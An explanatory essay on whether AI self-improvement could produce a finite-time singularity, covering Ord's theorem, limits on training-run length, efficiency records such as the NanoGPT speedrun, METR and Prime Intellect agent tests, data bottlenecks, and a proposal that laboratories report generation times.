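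Suppose the nth generation takes time Tₙ and adds Gₙ to ability. By Ord's theorem, ability reaches a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold.

- The generation times have a finite sum.
- The gains have an unlimited sum.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of generations can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, ability can never exceed its starting value plus that sum. If the generation times have a finite sum but the gains add up to infinity, every generation finishes before the date given by the sum of the generation times. Ability passes any given level after some finite number of generations, so it passes every finite level before that date.

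The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n years. The generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and we can group them after the first two:

**1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …**

Every bracket adds up to more than a half, and there are infinitely many brackets, so the sum is infinite. About 12,000 generations would finish in the first ten years, with the last taking about 43 minutes, but ability would still be finite on every date.

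If the nth generation takes 1/2ⁿ years instead, the times are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one year. The tenth generation takes less than nine hours, the 25th takes about a second, and infinitely many finish within the year. Ability then reaches infinity even if each generation adds the same fixed amount.

Large gains in each generation can't produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, generation times fall as 1/n and there is no singularity, even though each generation multiplies ability A by 2^A. In another, times fall as 1/n^1.01 and there is a singularity, although the nth generation adds only 1/n to ability.

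However, the process with a singularity would be far less dramatic to live through. If we measure time in years and start both processes at an ability of 1, the one without a singularity goes to 2, 8 and 2,048 in under two years, and its next value has over 600 digits. The one with a singularity takes about a hundred years to reach infinity, and after fifty years its ability is still only about 70. A singularity is a fact about the limit, which can be a poor guide to the next few years. Ord warns that his classification may not apply cleanly to a world where growth stops at some finite level.

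### Training runs with a minimum length

To see how a minimum generation time works, suppose each generation doubles capability and takes exactly one training run. The first run lasts 100 days.

If each training run doubles capability and lasts 100 days, three runs finish in a year and capability rises eightfold. If each run instead takes half as long as the last, the runs (100, 50, 25, 12.5 days and so on) take 200 days in total, so capability reaches infinity on day 200.

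Now suppose that no run can take less than ten days. The first four runs still finish after 187.5 days. The fifth would have taken 6.25 days but now takes ten, and so does every later one. Another 17 runs fit into the rest of the year, for a total of 21 doublings, or about a two-million-fold increase.

The result depends heavily on the minimum.

| Shortest possible run | Doublings in the first year | Increase in capability |
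|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 3 | 8 times |
| 50 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 25 days | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 10 days | 21 | About 2 million times |
| 5 days | 39 | About 550 billion times |
| None | Unlimited | Infinite on day 200 |

Any minimum training time above zero prevents a singularity, but a short one makes little practical difference. Davidson and Houlden think that software might improve by a factor of at most 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before it reaches a fundamental limit. If we apply the higher figure to capability in this example, development would reach the limit on day 200 with no minimum, around day 245 with a minimum of one day, and after nearly two years with a minimum of ten days.

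Halving the run in every generation is also very fast. Under Davidson's rule with N = 5, the run halves only once for every five doublings of capability, so each run takes about 87% as long as the one before. The runs then take 100, 87, 76 and 66 days, and so on, adding up to about 770 days. Only four generations finish in the first year, one more than with no shortening at all. A minimum of ten days would not apply until after the 17th generation, well into the second year.

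Ord and Davidson therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both allow training runs to shorten, and Ord agrees that AI might reach a singularity if they could keep shortening forever, but he expects training time to stop falling at some hard limit. Davidson's figure for the months to infinity is best read as a measure of how fast AI would improve before training time reached that limit.

### Fast growth without a singularity

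Ord doubts that generation times could get close to zero because the loops that improve AI take very different amounts of time. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but designing a better pretraining process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Quick loops improve only a small part of the whole. If an AI kept redesigning its scaffolding without changing the model inside, he expects the gains would soon run out.

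Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth depends on how much each generation adds. Growth is linear if each generation adds a fixed amount. If each adds a fixed percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth is exponential. If the percentage keeps rising, growth stays faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord suggests that an explosion with a fixed percentage would go through four phases.

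1. Human researchers drive progress, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research. Generation times fall, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a limit and levels off.

In the example with a ten-day minimum, the second phase lasts about six months, and capability then doubles every ten days. The limit in the fourth phase might come from the hardware, from neural networks as a method, or from a lack of training data on subjects that are hard to put into words. Ord points out that this limit might be well below the greatest physically possible intelligence.

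He also warns against treating the lack of a singularity as reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year. Companies would have less time for safety research, and society would have less chance to learn from moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger advantage than it does today.

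### What laboratories could report

An explosion would be hard to recognise from its early stages. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, ability would rise about 310 times in a year but would never become infinite, even though the early growth looks like the start of a singularity. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether a singularity is coming unless we already know the form of the growth equation.

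Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. The average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, even though its percentage of correct answers has only risen to 100%. Davidson's models measure how much research AI can do with a fixed number of chips, and Ord notes that infinite efficiency would not guarantee success at tasks where nobody can check the answers.

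Ord therefore proposes tracking generation times directly. He suggests governments might require leading laboratories to report them, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the reported time fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, that would be a clear warning, even if we couldn't tell where the decline would stop.

Developers publish few training times, so outsiders currently have little evidence. Training times alone would not be enough, because each generation also takes research and testing. If a laboratory cut its training runs from three months to one while research still took a year, its generations would be only about 13% shorter. A useful report would have to list the time spent on research, training and testing separately, and give the date each new model started work on its successor.

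## Can AI improve without waiting for a long training run?

A developer can improve its existing model while a new one trains. If those improvements are large enough, they speed up AI research before the run ends, and the length of the run matters less. Davidson left most of these improvements out of his estimates of the retraining delay. His Forethought note lists several, including better prompting, better tools and lower running costs.

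### Improving a model that already exists

The best-established way to improve a language model after pretraining is to do more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model. At Alibaba, about three days of this raised Qwen 3.8's success rate on software projects by six percentage points, but 1,000 updates at the same pace would take about two months, so it isn't always quick. It also needs good practice tasks. A model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it earns a reward. Forethought thinks rewarding each step would give developers much more data from every task, although they could make that change only once.

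Changing a model's harness, meaning the tools and instructions around it, takes far less time than a long training run, from seconds to perhaps weeks. A different harness alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. Few harness changes help that much, and a developer who already preserves all of a model's reasoning can't gain any more by preserving it.

A developer can also make inference (running a trained model) more efficient. One method is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits, so that the chips have less data to move. The same chips can then run more copies of the model or let each copy reason for longer. Extra copies speed up research less than proportionally. Forethought uses a rough rule in which research labour accounts for half of software progress, so ten times as much labour makes software progress about three times as fast (10^0.5).

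Longer reasoning improves the answer to one problem but doesn't change the model. The developer can make the improvement last by training the model on the better answers, so that it learns to reach them with less reasoning. This requires some training, but not a new pretraining run.

If researchers invent a better design, they can sometimes transfer the trained parameters to it. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, in a process it called "surgery", which saved months but left the model weaker than one trained from scratch. Davidson's spreadsheet assumes that an AI keeps everything it has learned whenever a better algorithm arrives, but a completely different design might not be able to use the old parameters.

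The most far-reaching possibility is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work as an employee does. Current models do a limited form of this, called in-context learning, in which they use their context (the text currently available to them) but their parameters stay the same. In-context learning is fast. Astra, for example, learned unfamiliar games this way within a single session. Forethought considers it much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, which takes 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. But in-context learning is less flexible than human learning and doesn't work over such long periods.

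Forethought expects in-context learning to improve greatly during an intelligence explosion. It thinks the model would probably have to store what it learns as internal "thoughts" instead of words, which might take a change as large as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Nobody knows how long such an invention would take, so although continual learning could help more than the other routes, it has the least evidence behind it.

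### Getting the same capability from a shorter run

Developers can also shorten the training run by finding methods that need less computation to reach the same result. The best public record of this is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model starts from the design of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with 124 million parameters, and must reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text.

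| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| Later in 2026 | 77.5 seconds |

The 2025 times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A student team at Yale set the May 2026 record with a small change to the network's attention mechanism, which lets the model relate each token to earlier ones. The change let them drop 30 updates from the run and saved 0.6 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, people then reached 79.7 seconds before an AI system built by the company Recursive cut the time to 77.5. The article puts this 2.2-second cut at 18% of the remaining distance to the hardware limit, which implies a limit of about 67 seconds. A method that needed less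 arithmetic would presumably lower that limit.

The record fell fifteenfold in the first eight months, but only about twofold in the next fourteen. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records to find out why. Nearly all of the first 20 records used or adapted already-published ideas. By March 2026, the total speed-up was 31-fold. Directly imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun a factor of 1.6.

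A leading AI company presumably used most of the published ideas already, so its training would speed up by far less than 31 times. If only the ideas invented during the speedrun were new to it, and all of them worked at its scale, a 90-day run would fall to 56 days. Some have worked on large models. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that began in the speedrun, has helped train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other tricks may work only on small models.

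Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient vary widely. METR cites two analyses of GPT-2 in which the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Emberson and Edelman assumed a factor of three a year for leading models, and Davidson and Houlden's doubling every six months equals a factor of four a year. The table applies these rates to a 90-day run, assuming the developer keeps the same chips and uses every gain to finish sooner.

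| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 times | 55 days | 33 days |
| 3 times | 30 days | 10 days |
| 4 times | 23 days | 6 days |

Falling training costs can make efficiency gains look larger than they are, because part of the saving comes from better and cheaper chips. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the original GPT-2 run, which took 168 hours on 32 chips, with his own run of 3.04 hours on eight newer ones. The cost fell from about $43,000 to $73, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. His run used about 220 times fewer chip-hours, but each newer chip did more work per hour and cost about $3 an hour instead of $8.

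Developers of leading models have mostly used efficiency gains to train better models, so their runs have stayed at about three months. The table shows how much shorter runs could become if developers used those gains to save time instead.

### Can AI find these savings?

Anthropic gives its models the task of speeding up code that trains a small language model. The best result was about three times the starting speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. That is a large gain in skill within a year, but it doesn't mean Anthropic could now train its own models 52 times as fast. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the task uses ordinary processors, while leading companies train on thousands of specialised chips with code that experts have spent years improving.

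How much training can be sped up depends heavily on the starting point. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, contributors to another contest cut the training time of a small model that works with tables of data from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, an 81-fold speedup. An improvement that large mainly reflects how much room for improvement the original code left.

In July 2026, METR (2026) tested AI agents on a problem with much less room for improvement. The agents started from the NanoGPT record of 85.56 seconds and worked without human help. METR compared their progress with what the same money would buy from people. Two experienced contributors had suggested that each 1% gain takes roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

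The agents GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to improve the record, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but they were a better investment than people only for the first few thousand dollars at most. At $2,500 for each 1% gain, $3,000 buys little more than 1%.

Cheaper inference would not have changed this result much, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR also tested only agents working alone, and people working with agents might do considerably better.

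Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) tested two agents on a version of the contest that counts updates instead of seconds. Over two weeks, they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result needed 2,930 updates, compared with 2,990 for the best human method. Needing fewer sequential updates would shorten the minimum length of a run on any number of chips, but saving 2% of them would cut less than two days from a 90-day run.

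Small gains can add up. METR found that the average gain from each human contribution and the effort behind it had both stayed roughly constant since January 2025, although it expected improvements to take more effort over time. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive gains of 1%, or about 1,100 hours of work based on the contributors' estimate. A company with thousands of capable agents could do this work very quickly if the agents could keep finding improvements and the hardware allowed them.

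### Does a new leader every seven weeks mean seven-week training?

New models appear much more often than every three months. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one index, and by its count the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks.

These intervals do not measure training time, because different companies take turns in the lead. Suppose three companies each release a model every 21 weeks, seven weeks apart, and each new model is the best so far. The lead changes every seven weeks, but each company could spend 13 weeks on training and another eight on research and testing.

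One company's release dates can mislead in the same way, since its training runs can overlap. Many releases also share a base model and differ only in their later training. These releases are evidence that a model can improve without new pretraining, but companies rarely say how much of the improvement came from each stage.

To estimate how fast AI can improve AI, we would need to know how long each model took to help produce a better one. We can't infer much about this from a seven-week lead for one company's model if its rival's next model was already in training when the leading model came out.

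### Do the quick routes run out?

In his Forethought paper, Ord expects an AI that only redesigns its own scaffolding to run out of gains quickly, because scaffolding is a small part of the system. Suppose the best possible scaffolding would double a model's usefulness, and each redesign captures half of the remaining gain. After ten redesigns, the model has nearly all of the benefit. Because the total gain is finite, Ord's theorem rules out a singularity, however little time each redesign takes.

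METR's experiment gives some evidence that an agent's gains soon slow down if the model stays the same. METR compares this to picking apples when only some are within reach. The agent picks those quickly and then has little left to do, even though people are still finding more. Running the same agent again doesn't double the gain. A better model may find more improvements, but if making it requires a long training run, the developer still has to wait.

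Vladimir Nesov makes a similar argument about learning in the online post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (August 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Nesov thinks language models reason quickly but learn slowly. He estimates that they produce text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, far above what Steinhardt's measure gives for the leading models of 2026. But they gain deep new skills only when somebody builds the next model, which takes weeks to months.

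Nesov expects that between 2028 and 2032, AI will become able to do all the work of building its successor. He thinks this wouldn't speed things up much, because computing power limits the work more than people do. Smaller models would train faster but would probably not be capable enough to do the research. Faster inference chips wouldn't reduce the amount of computation needed. He also expects the supply of computing power to grow more slowly from about 2028, and much more slowly after 2032, because of limits on chip production.

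If nobody invented a better way of learning, his timeline would continue as follows.

1. Between 2030 and 2034, AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work.
2. By 2034 to 2039, industry has converted to making robots, and the robots can build as many chips as human industry can.
3. The robot industry then doubles every year. Ten doublings increase the supply of computing power about a thousandfold by 2044 to 2050.

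At that point, Nesov expects each round of model-building to take a thousandth of the time. This is doubtful, because a thousandth of 90 days is just over two hours, while the latency limit for training Grok 3 on H100s is about nine hours. Larger models would take longer on the same technology. A thousand times as many chips could still train many models at once, which would help the search for new methods even if no single run became that short.

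Nesov presents the twenty-year wait in the post's title as an upper bound, not a prediction, and gives a 50% chance that a rapid takeoff happens by 2032. Someone could invent a faster way of learning at any time, and existing computers could run it. He thinks only that the first AIs to do research might not find it much sooner than humans would.

How much faster AI could improve without shorter training runs depends on how much of the development time is spent waiting for computers. As of early 2025, major models came one to two years apart. If a generation takes 15 months and training takes three of them, AI that did the rest instantly would produce a generation every three months, five times as fast. But some of the other 12 months would still be spent waiting for experiments to run, so the real gain would be smaller.

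A reader of Nesov's post objected that it would be unusual to go until the 2040s without a substantial new method. Another replied that more than 90% of progress in algorithms depends on growth in computing power, so if that growth slowed, progress in algorithms would slow too. A third thought the data supported this less well than people claim.

Forethought suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some new methods work well only in larger runs. That would halve r, Davidson's measure of the returns to research. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, so progress would not accelerate. Their typical value for an accelerating explosion would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and software would have to double about 17 times before the pace of progress doubled, instead of five or six times.

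### Running out of data

A model can also run out of useful data to learn from. Forethought considers the quantity of data, its quality, and whether it covers the necessary skills. It doesn't expect quantity to hold back a software intelligence explosion, because better algorithms can reach the same ability with less data and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. It is more concerned about quality and coverage.

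Developers currently improve training data by collecting work from human experts or by building practice tasks from software that people have written. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. It could do so by reasoning for longer or by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Both methods take computing power, and Forethought expects progress to slow when AI reaches that point.

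Thin coverage of new methods in the training data could become a problem earlier. Today's models understand the Transformer because they were trained on a huge number of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A model might then be as good as people at research with the old methods but worse than people with the new ones. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". AI could write the missing material, but that takes extra work, and text written by AI is often less effective for training than text written by people.

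The paradigm tax makes retraining harder to avoid. Better tools help a model use what it already knows, but a radically new method may require knowledge it doesn't have. The model could read a few papers on the method in its context, but these would be a poor substitute for the training that taught it the old method.

Forethought thinks these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In its example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If lack of data makes each step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still much shorter. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. The argument assumes that lack of data slows every step by about the same proportion, which has not been measured.

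One reader of Forethought's article suspected that an explosion could not accelerate until AI learned from as few examples as people do. Good researchers have to judge which ideas are promising, and when the field changes quickly, they have to do so with little experience. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that human researchers would keep doing the parts of the work for which there is little data. The explosion would then continue, but some of the work would move at human speed.

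Learning the other jobs in the economy would also take time. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in one job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share these recordings because they would help competitors. Forethought still expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

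Davidson thought an explosion was unlikely to finish in under ten months unless more efficient inference and other improvements after training brought large gains. If such improvements kept coming, his spreadsheet's five-month estimate without retraining would be a better guide than its 16-month estimate with retraining.

Even improvements that soon run out can shorten the wait for the next model. Suppose each generation takes nine months of research and three months of training, and better tools double the pace of research. The next model then arrives after 7.5 months instead of 12. Its developer can then improve the tools and instructions around that model, which may be able to use tools its predecessor could not.
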